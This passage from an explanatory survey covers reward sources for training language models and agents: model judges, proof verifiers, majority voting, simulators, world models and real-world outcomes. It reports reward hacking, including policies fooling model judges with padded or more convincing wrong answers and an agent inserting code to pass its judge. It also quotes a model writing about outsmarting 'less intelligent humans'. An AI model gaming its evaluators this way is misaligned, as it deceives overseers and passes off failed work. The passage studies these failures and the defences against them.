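Developers can use both kinds of reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training that sends each attempt to a checker or a reward model, depending on the task. Yin and colleagues used the two in sequence and found that the order mattered. Training on checked mathematics first and chat second gave their best mathematics score, 83.2%, and 48.8% on general requests. The reverse order gave 80.4% and 52.2%. Their models answered in one go, without long reasoning or tools, so the study doesn't show whether an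 agent that learns to repair software also gets better at work that no program can check.

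## Models that judge answers, including their own

For most tasks, there is no program that can check the answers and there are too few people to grade them. A language model can read almost any answer and return a score within seconds, so developers also use models as verifiers, and sometimes have a model score its own attempts. These scores can improve a model only if the judge can distinguish right answers from the wrong ones the model still produces.

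### When judging is easier than producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, a model writes many answers, reviews them and keeps the ones it accepts. The gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all of them. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then

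$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f} - p$$

Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right, 25 points more than among all the answers. If the judge instead accepts 90% of the wrong answers, this gap is zero, and training on its verdicts teaches the model nothing about which answers are right.

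Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models to measure the gap in accuracy between all of a model's answers and those it accepted as correct. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking should be much easier than solving, a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters got 8.8% of its answers right, compared with 25.8% of those it accepted. Smaller Qwen-2 models showed no gap, so even an easy check requires some reasoning ability. A model usually can't recognise a fact it has never learned, and on trivia questions the gap stayed below one percentage point at every size, although the largest model answered 41% correctly.

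Partly learned facts are an exception. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught open models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could supply it, and in most cases the gap closed with more training. When later taught a different cure, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, so using them as judges would reward outdated answers.

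The gap also closes when a model trains on answers it has judged correct. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models this way on arithmetic problems, and within two or three rounds the gap was close to zero, regardless of model size. The models became more accurate when given a few attempts, but they solved a smaller share of problems at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning often produces the same sharpening.

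*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine tests. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, probably because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

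### Answer checkers and step graders

In 2021 OpenAI researchers led by Karl Cobbe trained a separate model, a checker, to predict whether a solution to a school arithmetic problem was correct. The system wrote 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one the checker scored highest. With a checker, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

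In 2023 another OpenAI team, led by Hunter Lightman, trained a process reward model, a grader that scores individual reasoning steps, on about 800,000 human judgements of such steps. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. In principle, a process reward model also helps with credit assignment, because it can reward a good step even when the final answer is wrong.

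DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave three reasons they failed. General reasoning does not divide neatly into steps. Judging whether a single step is correct is hard, since models label steps unreliably and people cannot label enough of them. The policy also learns to exploit the grader, so developers have to keep retraining the grader. Formal mathematics may ease the labelling problem, and *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step grades for ordinary written proofs on the proof checker Lean.

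### Judges that reason, and judges that answer first

A judge can give only a verdict or write out its reasoning first. Song and colleagues found that for some medium-sized models, judging by verdict alone didn't help or made results worse, while judges that reasoned first always had a positive gap at medium and large sizes. Requiring both kinds of judge to accept an answer usually worked even better.

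But a policy can learn to exploit a model judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a policy on arithmetic problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy also filled its answers with extra brackets and web-page tags.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a subtler way for a model to exploit its judge. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered arithmetic problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the verdicts. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers had become more convincing, and other judges accepted them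 too.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|
| The same model | 91% |
| A larger Qwen3 model (14 billion parameters) | 77% |
| A Llama model | 57% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, all of which must accept | 55% |
| The same model, told to recompute the answer | 72% |
| The same model, required to write its own answer first | 1.2% |
| The same model, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

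(Zhou measured the fifth and sixth rows on a subset of 128 questions.) The last two methods work because the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own. The judge solved 93% of these problems, so it rarely reached the same wrong answer independently. Telling the judge to recompute was not enough, since it could still see the proposed answer and tended to accept it.

Using the judge's independent solutions as the reward kept false acceptances at zero but barely improved the policy's accuracy. Even rewarding exact matches with the true answer added only about 3 points, so this short experiment was unlikely to show a large gain from any reward.

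The remedy also gives up part of what made judging attractive, because a judge that has to solve the problem itself is no use on problems it cannot solve. In programming tests, writing a solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models also judge less accurately when they cannot improve the answer themselves.

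### Marking guides

An essay question or a request for medical advice has no single correct answer for the judge to write down first. Developers can instead ask experts for a marking guide, or rubric, and have a model apply it. For a question about sudden chest pain, a guide might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 3 for not offering a firm diagnosis and 2 for asking about medication. An answer that meets only the first two requirements earns 8 out of 10, or a reward of 0.8. This partial credit separates answers that a right-or-wrong verdict would treat alike. Zhou suggested using guides written in advance to extend the answer-first method to open-ended work, but did not test this.

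The judge can still make mistakes when it applies a guide. *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for agents, uses a model to judge parts of an agent's actions. When its developers used these judgements as a reward, the agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output, which led the judge to accept failures. Adding a check on style stopped this.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test of this approach, because a proof can be wrong in one subtle step and no program can check most proofs written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which DeepSeek published in November 2025, describes a system that learned to write and judge proofs, with three trained roles.

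The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs using the same criteria. If the verifier predicts $s'$ and the mathematician gave $s$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$.

With this reward alone, the verifier could get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. The second role, the meta-verifier, therefore checks whether the faults in the verifier's report are real and justify the score. DeepSeek trained it on reports that mathematicians had graded, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. That rise is weak evidence of better reports,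 since the verifier had been trained to get high grades from the same grader.

The prover writes a proof and then assesses it by the same guide. Its reward, if the format is correct, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score and $m$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. A sound proof that the prover correctly assesses earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the prover admits the flaw and nothing if it claims success. The best strategy is to find and repair the faults before finishing.

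As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes get harder to find. To help the verifier keep up, DeepSeek ran it many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the faults it reported. If enough confirmed reports gave the lowest score, the proof was labelled with that score, and if no report was confirmed, it was labelled 1. DeepSeek trained the next verifier on these labels, which entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds. It reports that they agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

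Repeated readings help for the same reason that repeated attempts do. If a model has a 10% chance of detecting a fault in one reading, it will almost certainly detect it at least once in 64 independent readings. If the model cannot detect the fault at all, more readings will not help.

At test time the system kept a pool of proofs for each problem, evaluated each proof 64 times and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

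### Successors and their blind spots

NVIDIA built on this design for the 2026 Olympiad. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra to write, judge and repair proofs in ordinary language. Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. For reinforcement learning, the team used DeepSeek's reward without the part for self-assessment, so a strong prover may not need that part.

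The system accepted a proof only if two models, grading it eight times each, gave it full marks all 16 times. The table shows the effect of this rule on 300 difficult proofs. A jury of three leading models from other companies supplied the reference grades.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 readings | 31.6% | 22.8% |
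| Two specialised models, 12 of 16 readings | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Two specialised models, all 16 readings | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The strict rule suits search because a rejected proof stays in the pool for further work, while an accepted wrong proof ends the search. The rule still accepted a proof with an invalid step and a conclusion that a counterexample refutes. All three Nemotron models had given that proof full marks on every reading.

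The models' own estimates for the Olympiad were also too high. Both the system's verifiers and the outside jury put its total at about 32 points, because they gave credit for proofs on two problems that the official graders gave only one point each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* found a larger error when model judges graded DeepSeekMath-V2 on a set of hard proofs. The average of their scores was 73.8, 11.9 points above the human rating. Combining the scores differently gave 57.7, 4.2 points below the human rating.

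*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce such errors by training on proofs from many different models, using labels that combine agreement among several models and human audits.

### Majority voting and a common error

Other methods use no experts, tests or answer key. The simplest is majority voting, which rewards each attempt whose answer matches the most common one in its group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard justification, which is that the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of attempts grows, provided the attempts are independent and each is right more than half the time. At 60% per attempt, a majority of 15 is right 79% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But when the model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick it, and training on the vote makes the error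 more common.

Suppose a model is asked how much a price changes overall if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The price ends 4% lower (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), but the model answers "no change" in 45% of its attempts and "4% lower" in 35%. In a group of 16 attempts, 7 might answer "no change", 5 might be right and 4 might give other answers. GRPO with majority voting would then give each "no change" an advantage of +1.13 and each right answer −0.88. With an answer key, each right answer would get +1.48.

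If each round of training multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, the shares change as follows.

| Rounds of training | "No change" (wrong) | "4% lower" (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 5 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Meanwhile, the reward rises towards its maximum, so training looks successful. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the model's most likely answer towards certainty, whether or not it is right.

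Majority voting can still raise accuracy. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the right answer is the most common one, given in 45% of attempts, and that the other 40 are like the price question, where a wrong answer is the most common. Accuracy starts at 41% and climbs towards 60%. The model has learned nothing new about any problem, and it can no longer solve the other 40, which it used to get right occasionally.

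*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that repeated training on majority-vote rewards will work as long as the majority answer is more accurate than a single attempt at every step. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that these rewards can track verified rewards even when some votes are wrong, but says it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

### A model's own confidence

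A model's confidence can also serve as the reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the case where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the base model $\pi_0$ gives to the whole answer. With the usual penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

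At $\beta = 1$ this squares every probability and rescales the results. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

Judging its own answers can help a model because writing one token at a time does not necessarily produce the answer it would rate most probable as a whole. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat taking the most probable token at each step. They describe the gain as making hidden knowledge easier to use, without adding new knowledge.

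### When weak rewards still work

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared scarce, noisy and self-supervised rewards in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts.

Training on very few problems did surprisingly little harm to some models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, trained on just eight problems, kept improving on them for about 300 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.7 points, about the same gain as at that step with 2,048 problems. A Llama model reached its highest training reward after only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

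To make the rewards noisy, the researchers replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science at 70%, but Llama models on those subjects and Qwen models on graph puzzles did worse at 50% and above.

Removing the answer key hurt results the most. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding the model's own certainty led to collapse in every setting.

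Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. The Llama models reached perfect training rewards faster and produced more varied answers, but their reasoning in mathematics often did not lead to the answer they gave, which suggests memorisation. To test this, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked examples with full reasoning. The model then improved under all three kinds of weak reward. Worked examples without the reasoning did not have the same effect.

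The Qwen results on MATH-500 need some caution because disputed evidence suggests that a larger model in the same family had seen those problems before. The Llama experiment is more convincing because the team changed the model's preparation and observed the difference. It implies that weak rewards work mainly when earlier training has already supplied the skill.

### Replacing the verifier with a reference answer

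Some methods drop the verifier but keep the answer key. In VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the model writes its reasoning $z$ and the training program then inserts the correct answer $y^*$. The reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer after its own reasoning:

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If the reasoning gives a 30% chance of the right answer, a verifier would return 1 for 30% of attempts and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree's score is less noisy. It can also distinguish between attempts that would all fail a check, since reasoning that raises the chance from 1% to 8% scores higher.

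The team trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions in many subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a model as verifier brought it to 65.9%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did equally well with either method.

The reward is exact only when a question has one correct answer with one possible wording. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. A good essay could take many forms, so the probability of one essay would be a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning behind it.

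### Whether a model can improve by its own judgement

The objection that self-judgement is circular has a precise version. Let $X$ be what the model should learn and $P_t$ its parameters after $t$ rounds. If the model generates and scores its own training data, and nothing else enters, then *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) shows that

$$I(X; P_{t+1}) \le I(X; P_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. This is an application of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) adds that an outside signal can raise the limit, but only by the information it carries beyond what the data already contain.

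The objection is decisive for facts about the world. A model cannot work out by reflection which drug cures a disease if its training data contain no evidence about it. The objection has much less force for questions whose answers follow from what the model already has. The best move in a Go position follows from the rules, so in this strict sense AlphaZero's training added no information about it. But the theorem ignores how much computation is needed, and working out the move took millions of games. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), though sceptical of self-improvement in language models, accepts that more computation can make existing information easier to use.

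In mathematics and logic, then, the practical question is whether the judge stays reliable while the policy trains against it. AlphaZero could correct its errors using the exact result of each game. The designs in this section differ in what they use in place of that result.

| Design | What enters from outside the model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, own confidence | Nothing | Can entrench common errors |
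| Solving the problem separately and comparing | Nothing, but a mismatch exposes an error | The judge must be able to solve the problem |
| Judge from another model family | What the other model learned | Errors that both models miss |
| Marking guide | The expert's requirements | The judge can misapply them |
| Trained proof verifier | Experts' grades | Errors unlike those in the graded proofs |
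| Reference answer | The answer | Only short answers with one wording |
| Running code or a proof checker | The result of the run | Only what the tests or formal statement cover |

Checking a model's answers for consistency is useful even though it adds no outside information. If two attempts at a question with one correct answer disagree, at least one is wrong. But the check does not show which, and matching answers can both be wrong.

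DeepSeekMath-V2 is the hardest case to classify. The process began with expert grades, but by the last two rounds the system was labelling its own training data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* warns that a judge that changes along with the policy, without recalibration, stops being an outside signal. DeepSeek compared the automatic labels with expert judgement, and experts graded the final proofs, so the judge had evidently not drifted far after two rounds. Nobody has published how many more rounds the process could run before it needs new human grades.

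## Simulated worlds and real consequences as sources of reward

If a model judge drifts along with the policy it scores, something outside both has to correct it. The most direct correction is to carry out an action and see what happens, such as whether a robot keeps hold of a block or a forecast comes true. But trying things in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so developers often train a policy first in a simulator, a program that calculates what would follow from each action.

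### Hand-built simulators

Engineers who build a robotics simulator describe the robot and its surroundings in numbers, such as the length of each finger, the mass of an object and the friction between the two. A physics program then calculates how everything moves. Because the program tracks the exact position of every object, it can compute rewards that would be hard to measure on a real robot.

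In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI describes teaching a robot hand with 24 joints to turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. If $d_t$ is the angle between the block and its target at step $t$, the reward was

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. Turning the block 10 degrees closer earns 0.17, with angles in radians, and turning it back loses the same amount. The hand therefore gains nothing by rocking the block to and fro. After each success it received a new target, up to a limit of 50 in a row.

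A policy trained in a single fixed version of the simulator learned the task from about three years of simulated practice, but it usually failed at the first target on the real hand. No simulator reproduces friction and motors exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's version of them. OpenAI addressed this with domain randomisation, which varied the friction, the masses, the size of the block, the strength of the motors and many other properties between attempts, so that no policy could rely on one set of values. The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to how the block behaved in the current attempt.

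| Version of the simulator used in training | Typical number of successes in a row on the real hand (median of 10 trials) |
|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 13 |
| Everything except the physics randomised | 2 |
| Nothing randomised | 0 |

Randomisation raised the practice needed to about 100 simulated years, which OpenAI's computers completed in about 50 hours, roughly 17,500 times faster than real time. The transfer was still imperfect. The policy that managed 13 successes on the real hand typically reached the limit of 50 in the simulator.

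In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone called Swift in simulation, rewarding it mainly for progress towards the next gate. It practised for the equivalent of 23 days in under an hour. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how the real drone differed from the simulated one, added those differences to the simulator and trained a little longer. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time.

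In drone racing, a small amount of real data corrected a large amount of simulated practice. This worked because engineers already understood the physics of a small drone very well and a race has a clear winner.

### Training inside a learned world model

Nobody can write down the rules of a busy kitchen in the same way. The alternative is a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict what will happen after each action. MuZero learned such a model for board games and Atari games, and used it to search for good moves. The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use their models mainly for practice.

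Dreamer repeats three steps. It acts in the real environment (which may itself be a video game) and stores what happens. It trains the world model to predict the next state and the next reward from the current state and the action. Then it trains its policy and value function on sequences that the world model generates, without acting in the real environment.

These imagined sequences are short, about 15 steps, because prediction errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, a 15-step sequence is free of errors 86% of the time, and a 500-step sequence less than 1% of the time. The value function estimates the reward beyond the last imagined step.

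The third version, DreamerV3, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Finding a diamond requires a long chain of steps, such as collecting wood, making tools and mining iron. The program received a reward for each of 12 milestones.

A learner can exploit the errors of a world model just as it exploits the errors of a reward model. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed this in *World Models*. Their program had to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived. They trained a world model on recordings of random play, then used evolutionary search to find a small controller that survived for a long time inside the model. One early controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from ever firing, but the monsters in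 the real game still fired.

To fix this, they made the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. The table gives average scores. Moving at random in the real game scored about 210.

| Temperature | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

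At low temperatures the controller scored close to the maximum in the model but no better than chance in the game. The best score in the game came from training in a more random model, where the controller did only moderately well. A trick that depends on one exact error in the model fails when the predictions keep changing. Too much randomness made the task so hard that the controller learned less.

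Dreamer is also protected by its continued return to the real environment. If the policy exploits an error in the world model, its next real attempts produce data that contradict the model, and training corrects the model. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) gave up this protection to test what an agent could learn from recorded data alone. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside its world model. It became the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself, but it did so in only 0.7% of attempts.

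World models have also become much more general. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world that a person or an agent can move through in real time, at 24 frames per second. The worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. Demis Hassabis, who leads the lab, has predicted that world models could have a "ChatGPT moment", but he regards cost and technical hurdles as the biggest obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

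Genie 3 generates scenery and movement but not a reward. If a developer asks an agent to find the red forklift in a generated warehouse, something else has to judge whether the agent found it. Google DeepMind let its game-playing agent SIMA 2 practise in such worlds with a Gemini model setting tasks and scoring the attempts, so the reward had all the weaknesses of model judges. The worlds also stay consistent for only a few minutes, which is much too short for an agent to learn to run the warehouse.

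### Language models that set their own tasks

A simulator gives a learner somewhere to act, but somebody has to choose what it should practise. In self-play, the opponent solves this problem. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent for language models in *Absolute Zero*, where one model both invents small programming tasks and tries to solve them. A Python interpreter checks the tasks and the solutions.

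Every task involves a program, an input and an output, with one of them missing. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The interpreter first runs each proposed program twice, and rejects it if it crashes or gives different results. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar{r}$ over several attempts:

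$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer's reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of 8 attempts, 0.5 if it succeeds in 4, and zero if it always or never succeeds. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for tasks the solver can only just manage. These are harder than tasks with a 50% success rate, where a verdict gives the most information, but rewarding them keeps the difficulty rising as the solver improves.

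Training used no human-written problems and started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on average in mathematics, a subject they had not practised. Coding models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics.

The phrase "zero data" applies only to this last stage of training, because both base models had already learned from a huge amount of human text. They belong to the family of models that improved at mathematics even when Shao and colleagues gave them random rewards, so part of the gain may be skill they already had. Zhao and colleagues also found that a Llama model wrote about outsmarting machines and "less intelligent humans" in one reasoning text, so automatic tasks and an exact checker don't rule out worrying behaviour.

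The larger limit is that an interpreter only shows what programs do. A model can learn an unlimited amount about programs by running them, but it can't learn in this way whether a drug works.

### One result a month

Some facts can only be learned from real outcomes, which often arrive slowly. Suppose a developer wants to train an assistant on whether its advice improves people's health, and each piece of advice takes a month to show an effect. A user who tries one piece of advice at a time supplies 12 results a year. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million attempts, and one user would need about 440,000 years to supply that many results. By comparison, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours.

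If each user produced one result a month, collecting 5.3 million results would take 44 years with 10,000 users and about five months with a million. But each result would still take a month, however many users there were. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each using attempts from the latest version of the model, so at one step a month it would take 867 years. Developers would have to learn much more from each step or use attempts from older versions of the model.

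Real results are also noisy, because a person's health depends on many things besides the advice. In the earlier example of an agent, detecting that one choice raised the success rate from 25% to 35% took about 300 attempts. A single user would need 25 years to supply that many, while 300 users could supply them in a month. Detecting a gain of one percentage point in a month would take about 30,000 users.

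Physical experiments add expense and danger. At a panel in September 2025, the physicist Kyle Cranmer argued that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and nearly free, but that even harmless physical experiments take time and money. Another panellist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*). A learning program could in principle steer the collider's protons, a job that people now do, but one mistake would melt the beam pipe. Silver, also on the panel, recommended using reinforcement learning where mistakes are small and the system can learn from them to avoid big ones.

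### Learning from experiments, forecasts and users

Laboratories can make up for slow experiments by running many at once. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing proteins outside living cells. Robots made and tested the mixtures, and the model used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, but in only six rounds, so the model had few opportunities to learn from the results. The cost of producing the protein fell by about 40%. Like the evolutionary searches described earlier, this was a search guided by real measurements, and it left the model's weights unchanged.

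Forecasts offer a way around the delay, because the past is full of questions whose answers are already known. A developer can ask a model about events that happened after its training text ends and score it at once. The usual reward is based on the Brier score:

$$r = -(q - o)^2$$

Here $q$ is the probability the model gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% earns −0.21 on average, a forecast of 50% earns −0.25, and a forecast of 100% earns −0.30. An honest estimate scores best on average, so the model can't gain by overstating its certainty.

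Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. It matched or beat the accuracy of much stronger models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, and its probabilities became much better calibrated. In a simulation on the betting site Polymarket, its bets would have returned more than 10%. Past questions are limited in number, though, and they teach a model only to predict. They don't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which an agent needs to know.

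User behaviour can arrive much faster. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the company described training the model behind this feature on those decisions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

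$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent unless it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day and needed only about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

Cursor's feedback is as plentiful as feedback from simulated games because the outcome arrives within seconds. But it doesn't measure everything the developers care about, because a programmer who accepts an edit may not find a fault in it until the next month, after the reward has been assigned. Developers who use real outcomes as rewards often face this trade-off, since faster signals tend to be weaker evidence of lasting benefit.

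### "Reward Is Enough"

Real outcomes could in principle teach far more than a single skill. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton make a strong version of this argument. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to see nuts, climb, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. The goal is simple, but pursuing it well in a rich environment takes many abilities, so nobody has to design a separate goal for each one.

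Vamplew and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, criticize the use of a single number as the reward. They argue that many goals conflict, such as a robot's speed and its safety, and that combining them into one reward means deciding how to trade them off before training. An agent that learns about each goal separately could change the trade-off later, which they consider safer.

Abel and colleagues (2021) found a mathematical limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They studied rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and can turn left or right in each, and its designer wants it to turn the same way in both. Write $V_{LR}$ for the total reward from turning left in the first room and right in the second. Each room contributes its own reward, whatever happens in the other, so

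$$V_{LL} + V_{RR} = V_{LR} + V_{RL}$$

The two consistent policies therefore can't both score higher than the two inconsistent ones, whatever rewards the designer chooses. The problem disappears if the agent's situation includes a memory of its last turn. The result limits how designers can write rewards, but it doesn't refute the broader hypothesis. Precup and Singh co-wrote both papers.

The hypothesis also leaves open how much experience an agent would need. Evolution needed a vast amount, so even if reward is enough in principle, learning from reward alone may be far too slow without a head start from human knowledge.

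### The "Era of Experience"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) turned the hypothesis into a research programme. It divides the recent history of AI into eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero learned from their own play but were confined to closed worlds, each with one precisely defined reward. In the era of human data, language models gained a wide range of skills from human text but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The next era is meant to combine that range of skills with the ability to discover knowledge.

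They mainly distinguish human prejudgement from grounded rewards. In prejudgement, for example, an expert judges an assistant's health advice before anyone has followed it. A grounded reward measures what happened, such as the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. Under prejudgement, the assistant can't learn a better strategy if the expert fails to appreciate it. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which human evaluators might well have marked down.

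Grounded rewards can come from people. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good describes a consequence, while an expert who reads the recipe only predicts one. By this standard, much of today's training is grounded, including training that uses test suites to run a program. Most training on human preferences isn't, because the evaluators never experience the results.

Another part of the programme is for agents to learn from long streams of experience. Most conversations with a language model start afresh, and the goal is only to answer well now. An agent with a long stream would keep what it learns for months or years and could accept short-term losses for a later gain. A language tutor, for instance, could learn over a year which exercises led to better exam results.

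Such an agent would also plan with a world model of its user and surroundings. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, a health assistant would predict the effect on the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct its predictions using the real measurements. Silver and Sutton argue that reasoning learned only from human text inherits human mistakes. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved on from each view by testing it against the world.

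They wrote that progress from human data was demonstrably slowing, but OpenAI's base models have since improved much faster, as Pachocki's figures show. Their claim about going beyond human data has held up better. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more, and models trained on both text and reward have since solved problems that no person had solved.

The weakest point in Silver and Sutton's argument is the supply of rewards. They say that the world offers plenty of grounded signals, including profit, exam results, energy use and likes. But each is an imperfect proxy, and many of the most valuable arrive slowly. Even with a grounded reward such as exam results, a tutor could raise its reward by teaching to the test.

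### Simulated universes or the real one

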